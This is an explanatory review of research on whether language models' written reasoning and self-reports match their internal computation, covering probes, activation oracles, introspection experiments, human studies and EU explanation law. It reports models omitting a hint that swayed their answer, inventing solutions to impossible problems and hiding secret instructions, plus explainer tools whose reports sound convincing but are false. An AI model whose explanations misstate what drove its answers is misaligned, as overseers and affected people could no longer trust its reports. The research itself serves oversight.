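For 215 of 522 general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. By contrast, on a question about Python, the probe's top prediction was at first the answer for an older version of the language. The prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

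This evidence is stronger than a probe result alone, because the forced answers show that the model could already use the information. The researchers also stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence passed a set threshold, and took the probe's answer. On general knowledge questions, this kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, a lower threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens, so even there much of the later text rarely changed the result.

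Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", which goes a little too far. Their probe was well calibrated, so at 90% confidence it would be wrong about one time in ten, and going through the options again is a sensible way to catch those errors. They also found that the model wrote a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a reversal less than half as often when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045 per step), so its expressions of doubt carried some information. A reader would still get the timing wrong, because the text presents the options as open when one is already much more likely than the others.

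### Separating what a model represents from what it will write

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe has found by changing the activations along the direction the probe has learned. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) did this with maths problems in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*. Many of the problems had missing or contradictory information, but they could expect models to "solve" them anyway. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's text would treat it as solvable.

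Both probes worked on all seven models and learned different directions. The second probe's output changed more than the first's when a model invented a solution to an impossible problem, and similarly when the model was warned that a problem might be unsolvable. With the stronger of two warnings, on 55% of Gemma 4 31B's impossible problems only the second probe's classification flipped, and on 8% only the first's flipped. Pushing the activations along these directions could make models decline impossible problems more often, which suggests that the directions affect the output.

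The first probe's name, "knowledge", may overstate what it detects. Its training labels came from the data set, not from the model, so it may have learned to recognise signs of a tampered problem that the model itself does not associate with solvability.

### Turning activations into words

A probe's verdict gives no reason. VERITAS, the method introduced in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to detect unfaithful reasoning in terms that people can read. It relies on an existing tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, for the current token and later ones:

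J = average of Σ ∂(final activations at t′) / ∂(activations at t), summed over all t′ from t onwards

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones those activations make the model more likely to write.

VERITAS divides each chain of thought into five equal phases. For each layer and phase, it computes the average difference in activations between paired faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question. The lens then gives the five words that best match each difference. These include "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess", which were all more prominent in faithful reasoning. For a new text, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match these words, where the matches occur and how they change from one layer or phase to the next.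 A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the text as faithful or unfaithful.

Wang and colleagues tested it on five data sets. In BonaFide, every answer follows a misleading hint, and a text counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. Experts labelled the texts in the other four. The scores below are for activations from Qwen3-4B. Each score is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful texts, so guessing would score 50%.

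| Data | VERITAS | Probe on the last token | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 85.2% | 81.9% | 58.1% |
| Algebra | 76.5% | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| Logic | 71.9% | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| Common misconceptions | 76.8% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Biomedical questions | 64.1% | 51.7% | 44.4% |

VERITAS averaged 74.9%, and 73.7% with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternative averaged about 65% in each case. VERITAS's lead over the language model reader is probably due in part to the reader's small size, only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In BonaFide, the reader only had to notice whether a text admitted using the hint, and a stronger model might well have done much better.

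A more basic problem is that the activations mostly came from the wrong model. Ten models wrote the texts in BonaFide, and four wrote the others, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the finished texts to a "replay" model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded its activations. Words such as "assess" therefore describe how Qwen3-4B processed a text by GPT-4o-mini, and cannot show how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer. VERITAS may still be a good detector, since a model's activations can contain signs of a weak argument that don't appear in its written verdict. Supporting the claim that VERITAS puts the computation behind an answer into words would require tests on texts that the replay model wrote itself, with experiments that suppress the words VERITAS finds and check whether the answer changes.

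## Training models to report on their own computation

VERITAS uses a fixed procedure to turn activations into words. Researchers can instead train a language model to describe a computation, if they have correct descriptions to train it on. They can get these descriptions from experiments, but not from human-written explanations such as those in e-SNLI. For example, if deleting a hint from a question changes a model's answer from B to C, researchers can use "without the hint, the answer would change to C" as a training example, because it is true of that model.

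### Three questions that experiments can answer

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of experiment on a *target* model and trained an *explainer* model to predict the results.

One question was what a feature responds to. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The training answers were labels from Neuronpedia, which language models had written after reading texts that activate each feature. This practice goes back to *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023), in which one language model described the neurons of another. To score a description E, a simulator that sees only E predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text:

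score(E) = average correlation between the real activations and those predicted from E

This is simulatability for a single feature. The explainer's prompt contains the feature's direction, inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, but not the texts.

The explainer also has to predict whether swapping an activation changes the target's output, and to what. For example, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace an activation in that run with one from its run on "Rome is the capital of" and record the resulting output.

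The last question was which parts of the input affect the target model's answer. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer model predicts what the target would answer without that line.

All three cases use the same kind of training loss as the e-SNLI networks, but the explainer's output has to match a fact about the target instead of a person's explanation.

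The table shows how often explainers predicted the whole result correctly, including the new output if there was one. The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and "the other model" is whichever one is not the target.

| Experiment | Target | Trained copy of the target | The other model, trained | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
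| Swapping activations | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing the hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing the hint | Llama | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training made the biggest difference, but each model also explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li and colleagues call this self-explanation in a loose sense, because only a copy of the target model is trained.

The pattern was similar for features. A language model judge scored descriptions of new Llama features by comparing them with the Neuronpedia labels. Llama's descriptions averaged 76 out of 100 and Qwen's averaged 70, while reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 59. Llama also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

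The labels were often poor. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but its label described technical terms related to computation. The researchers read 100 descriptions that the judge had given a zero and blamed the explainer outright for only about 27. In the simulator test, the explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, apparently because imitating noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

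### Teaching models to admit to a hint

The hint experiment responds directly to Chen and colleagues' finding that models often leave a hint out of their explanations. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer on two thirds of the test questions. After training, it usually predicted both the change and the new answer correctly.

This still falls short of an honest explanation. The trained copy answers a direct question about the hint in a fixed format, and nobody tested whether it would mention the hint unprompted. It also has an easy way to get the right answer, which is to ignore the hint, work out its own answer to the question and compare. Llama can't do that for Qwen, because the two models have learned different things and make different mistakes. This could explain much of the 25-point gap between them.

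Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like condos or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Five numbers described each option, and each person had randomly assigned weights for those numbers. The training data contained only the choices, never the weights. When the models were asked how heavily they had weighted each number, their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

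A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice not in those examples. The correlations for preferences that nobody had planted also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. A heart-disease model with this ability could report roughly how much weight it gave to peak heart rate and to chest pain, and a hospital could check the report against the model's diagnoses.

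### Asking questions about activations

The explainers above answer one type of question each. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

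h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars denote the length (norm) of a vector, so the added vector is always as long as h. The roughly one million training examples came from three tasks: answering questions about the target's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The correct answers all came from the text, so the training needed no experiments on the target.

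In the tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the text. In one, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method for reading activations. In another, the target followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best existing method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a prompting trick that did not use the activations did better than the oracle.

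An oracle might only be reconstructing the target's text from the activations and answering from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for three open models correctly named details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The open models got more than 80% right when asked directly, so an oracle is mainly useful when a model's own answers conceal information.

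*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two further problems. Such tools can pass existing tests using only the target's conversation, without its activations. They also often report their own knowledge instead of the target's, so an oracle that answers "Paris" may have got the answer from its own weights.

Oracles also tend to answer even when their confidence is low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried sampling several answers and using the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the same signal to study when to trust an oracle. Agreement can filter out random guesses, but not mistakes that an oracle makes consistently.

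### Do models have privileged access?

Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. If models have something similar, their self-explanations could contain information that no outside observer could get from their behaviour. Mayne and colleagues attributed the small advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones to privileged access.

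Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked a model, for instance, what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, without letting it write the answer first. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a different model on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more data did not close the gap.

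They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although this training had included no predictions. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even with no training for the task.

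The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, which is the case that matters most for explanations. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude could notice concepts added directly to its activations. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded Claude's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and gave no false alarms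 in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that colourful details in the successful reports, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

### The case for a simpler explanation

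In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues argue that an accurate self-report is not enough to show introspection, because an outsider might be just as accurate. They asked models whether their own text had been generated at a high or low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models that judged the same text. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues add that a model might predict itself better than it predicts another model only because the two models differ.

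Singh and colleagues apply a similar argument to Li's explainers and to activation oracles. A model's layers already use its activation format, while another model first has to learn to translate it. A model would therefore explain itself better than another model would, even without a special ability to monitor itself.

Li and colleagues' own results on features support this. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with very similar activations, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did (77 against 76). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 when it had to learn from scratch how the smaller model's activations translated into its own, but 74 when the researchers fitted a translation first. In a further test, an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B described the original's features better than the original did, by 57 to 43. So the advantage seems to depend on how similar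 the two models are, and being the same model adds little or nothing.

Binder's results need a different explanation, because the predicting model received no activations. Binder and colleagues suggest *self-simulation*. When a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model information that outsiders lack, but don't count it as introspection, because the model is only doing its usual task with one more step. This distinction matters less for explanations than it seems, because a model that can accurately simulate its answer without a hint can truthfully report that the hint mattered.

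Singh and colleagues propose that models in the injection experiments detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections in the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the options were "nothing", "a manipulated prompt" and "an injected thought", neither model could reliably tell the last two apart.

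This account has to explain how Claude also named the concept. Once a model has answered "yes", the injected pattern may simply push it towards the word "dust". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, partly fits this. It found that models can detect an injection but can't reliably identify the concept and often fall back on common words. On the other hand, random patterns should be at least as unusual as "dust", but Opus 4.1 noticed them less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger.

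Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported them only 0.3% of the time by default, but 39.9% of the time after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, where perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common. The model therefore detected more than just that something was wrong, but it was far from identifying the concepts reliably.

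### An experiment that would separate the two readings

A decisive test would change a model's computation without changing the text. Suppose researchers strengthen the influence of chest pain while a model diagnoses heart patients, and keep only the patients whose diagnosis stays the same. They then remove the intervention and ask the model which details mattered. Self-simulation would give the wrong answer, because it would reproduce the model's usual reasons. The model could get the right answer only from the activations of the original run, which its attention heads can still access.

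The researchers would also give those activations to a different model, with equal training and a fitted translation. They could check the translation by testing whether the second model can use it to continue the first model's text. If the second model reports the influence of chest pain equally well, shared representations explain the advantage. If the first model still does clearly better, that would be good evidence of privileged access. The experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama was a partial version of this test. With the fitted translation, Llama nearly matched the target's own copy on features. On whole activations, it scored 34 in the simulator test, compared with 50 for the target's own copy, so either the translation or Llama's reading of the activations is flawed.

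Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its own states, which even a clear success would not provide. They point out that a simple rule printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too large could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything. A hospital could still accept such a rule if its reports were correct.

### Better reports or better-sounding ones

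The more practical risk is that training makes a model's reports convincing without making them more accurate. This can happen with *natural language autoencoders*, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description's score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so the method needs no labels. But a false detail doesn't lower the score if the second model can ignore it. On three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the descriptions were readable and informative, but they also made false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these claims less frequent.

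Training on experimental results avoids that problem, but an explainer can learn which results are common. In Li and colleagues' raw data, most swaps left the output unchanged, while swaps at certain positions and layers always changed it. An explainer could have scored well by memorising those positions and layers, so the researchers balanced the data. Explainers still did fairly well without seeing the inserted activation. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still above Llama's 54.1% with the activation. Good guesses about how Qwen behaves therefore explain most of the apparent ability to read activations.

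The main safeguard is to score reports on interventions that were not in the training data. If a heart-disease model has been trained to report which details affected its diagnosis, researchers can change details in new patients' records and count how often the diagnosis changes as the report implies. A report that cites chest pain is marked wrong if changing chest pain has no effect, however fluent the report is. Holding out whole kinds of intervention also helps. A model trained only on deletions may have learned just what deletions usually do, so researchers can test whether it also predicts what happens when a patient's heart rate rises by 20 beats per minute.

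Trained models have had mixed results on kinds of question they weren't trained to answer. Li and colleagues trained explainers only on single features, then tested them on whole activations. Llama's descriptions of its own activations scored 50 in the simulator test, compared with 39 for reusing the nearest training label. Qwen's descriptions scored only 21. Binder and colleagues' models improved on one test that closely resembled their training, but showed no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

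## What readers and the law ask of an explanation

Even an accurate report of a model's computation is of little use to someone who misreads it, and an inaccurate one can make a wrong answer look right. The tests so far mostly compared explanations with models, and far fewer experiments measure what people do with the explanations. European law also lets people demand to know how an automated system decided to refuse them credit.

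### Six layouts for the same answer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of written reasoning affects how well people check it. They had GPT-5 answer maths, logic and factual questions in six formats, and kept 27 questions that it answered correctly in all six. They then planted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts.

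The 50 participants had responded to announcements in university classes. In the main task, each saw one question in all six formats and had to point to the faulty step, if there was one. For a different question, they rated how much they would rely on each format. At the end, they chose an overall favourite.

| Format | What the reader sees | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct texts | Planted mistakes located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
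|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, without worked reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Chain of thought | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Self-consistency | One chain of thought and how many others agreed with its answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
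| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Participants liked Plan-and-Solve best, but they located planted mistakes in it no better than in a direct answer. It also gave them unearned confidence. At the end, 16 of the 50 participants said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in a decision. Only 4 chose the ordinary chain of thought, even though participants had found nearly every mistake in that format.

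The gap in preference is much weaker evidence than the gap in performance. Plan-and-Solve won by only 13 votes to 11, and when people rated the formats one at a time, they said they would rely on the chain of thought slightly more. The false-alarm rates are also weak evidence. Each person judged each format once in this task, so 7.7% and 19.2% are what 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 judgements would give. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of the mistakes is harder to attribute to chance, even with so few judgements.

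Lim and colleagues also emphasize Least-to-Most. More people chose it than any other format as the best for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. Their choice was roughly right, since people located 90.5% of the mistakes in it. But that figure is not fully comparable with most of the others, because only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts had mistakes planted in the factual questions.

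Visible structure may help readers see how a text is organised but not which parts matter. With Buffer of Thoughts, 64% of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, the highest share for any format. Yet participants agreed least about which of its steps led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was 0.11, compared with 0.30 for the chain of thought, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

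### Persuasive when wrong

People who know that a text may contain a planted mistake read it more suspiciously than most users would. In ordinary use, the greater danger is that an explanation stops people from looking for mistakes. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase reliance on incorrect outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that two 2026 studies, one led by Shramay Palta and the other by Shutong Fan, found that people often consider a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

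Rule sets have the same problem. Employees who tested GloVE's rules found them more useful but predicted hardly any better with them. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the reader's expertise matters. Technical terms in a diagnosis may impress someone without medical training, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. A study of students therefore can't show how a cardiologist would handle the same text, and patients may not understand an explanation that a cardiologist approves.

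### What a useful rationale has earned

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning how far they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They argue in part that current faithfulness tests do not suit language models. Most of these tests change the input and compare the outputs, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also keep assigning a sentiment to a review after researchers have removed every word that expressed one. If another model rewrites the input, the new text may contain unrelated patterns that affect the answer.

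These are good reasons for better controls, and some of the tests already include such controls. Matton and colleagues asked the question about the two nurses 100 times, Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches, and Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of rewritten ones. The film review is also a weak argument against testing. If a model cites the word "dull" but gives the same answer without it, its explanation is at least doubtful. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that one can read such a result as evidence of unfaithfulness.

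They keep faithfulness as a goal because, in their view, an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". But they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. In their medical example, the model presents the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. This use hardly depends on faithfulness, because the doctor can check each claim against the patient's record. However, someone contesting a decision the model has already made needs to know what that decision depended on, and a good argument for the same outcome could lead them to challenge the wrong thing.

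Wang studies a related problem, in which a language model predicts what *people* will choose and explains why. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will turn down a gamble, and attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Wang would credit the model with a prediction and a plausible rationale. A second model that was told the choice and asked for a reason could have given the same explanation, so the explanation does not show that loss aversion caused the choice.

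Wang argues that to earn credit for an explanation, a researcher must first specify what it is supposed to be right about, then find evidence that fits it but would not fit a merely plausible story. To test for loss aversion, a researcher could present the same outcomes as gains to some people and as losses to others, or choose gambles for which loss aversion and a general dislike of risk predict different choices. A successful test would support the explanation only for the task and population tested.

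The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang accepts that a rationale may count as an explanation for a user if it helps that user understand, contest or act on a decision, and objects only when researchers treat it as evidence of what caused the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that a fluent text can be false. The papers disagree about which experiments to run next. Herrewijnen and colleagues want to measure whether people decide better with explanations than without them, whereas Wang holds that a made-up story can be useful too. Applying Wang's standard to a model's account of its own answer would require intervening on the model, which is the kind of test Herrewijnen and colleagues trust least.

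Wang's standard is better for decisions that people may want to contest. Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would help its users decide, but a rejected loan applicant would learn nothing from it about the rejection.

### The procedure "actually applied"

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The Vienna court that had to enforce the decision saw clear signs that the information was also "contrary to the facts", and asked the EU's highest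 court what the agency had to tell her.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people subject to such decisions can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

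The judgment therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and readable. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so a printout of a network's weights would fail despite being perfectly faithful. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

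The judgment is less specific about how to check that an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the account. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements, and it set no threshold for fidelity or any other measure. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In such cases, an official may do the checking with an expert's help.

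### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right that also covers decisions in which an official or employee uses a system's output. This right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations", which must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

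The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excluded, and only where EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A heart-disease classifier that was high-risk only because it was part of a regulated medical product would not be covered.

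It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 as of December 2026. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not named in the listed exceptions. In July, however, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the new timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

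The right arguably exists already, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, but it may have nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. If a fully automated system refuses someone a loan in the meantime, the GDPR and the 2025 judgment give them a firmer basis for requesting an explanation. The uncertainty matters more to applicants when an employee made the decision with the help of a score.

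### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €2,000 a month, spends €900 of it on existing debts and moved house eight months ago. The bank has extracted a rule set that matches the network on 95% of past applications. The rule for this case is:

IF debt payments are above 40% of income THEN refuse.

The bank also gives the application and the refusal to a language model, which writes:

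*Your debt payments are high for your income, and your recent move makes your finances harder to assess.*

The rule is short and names the data it relies on, so it meets the judgment's requirements for form. The complete rule set might not meet them if it is as long as RuleSHAP's. The rule also may not describe what the network "actually applied" to this applicant. Despite the 95% fidelity, the network may have relied on something that tends to accompany debt rather than on debt itself, as with age and peak heart rate in the heart patients.

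The bank can test the rule by lowering the debt payments to €790 and running the network again with everything else unchanged. If the result is still a refusal, the rule is wrong for this applicant, however high its average fidelity. If the result is an approval, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that payments of €790 would have led to approval, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested. The bank should also vary the other details, because the postcode, which the rule leaves out, might also have contributed to the refusal.

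A formal abductive explanation could guarantee that certain details were enough for a refusal, but the applicant would still not know which change would reverse it. If the bank made its decisions with a short rule set, as Rudin recommends, those rules would be the decision procedure itself, with no surrogate to check.

The rationale is easier to read than the rule, but readers have less reason to believe it, because the model that wrote it had no access to the network. Like the agency's statement about equal weighting, it is specific and sounds reasonable, but that doesn't show it is correct. To test the claim about the recent move, the bank would have to change the time at the current address at several levels of debt. If the network's output never changed, the bank should delete the claim.

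An omission would be just as serious. If the network had used the postcode and the rationale had left it out, Zaman and Srivastava might call the rationale incomplete instead of unfaithful. This distinction would not help the bank, because the applicant has a right to understand which personal data the bank used.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that language models are poor at identifying what would change their own answers, so the bank could not solve the problem by having the model both make the decision and explain it. A better procedure is to run the model on altered applications, several times each if its answers vary, to find what would change the decision, and then use the language model only to put the result into plain words. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. They also warn that the model may omit or invent causes while rewording, so someone has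 to check the final text against the test results.

If a loan officer made the final decision, Article 86 would require the bank to explain what part the network's output played in it, which neither explanation does. The officer may always follow the network, or may have decided this case because of a doubtful payslip. No analysis of the network can reveal this, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that the officer's own account may be unreliable too. An explanation that named the recent move would hardly be "meaningful" if the move had made no difference to either the network or the officer. A bank might still argue that it needs to give only a general account of the main elements, because Article 86 does not include the words "actually applied".
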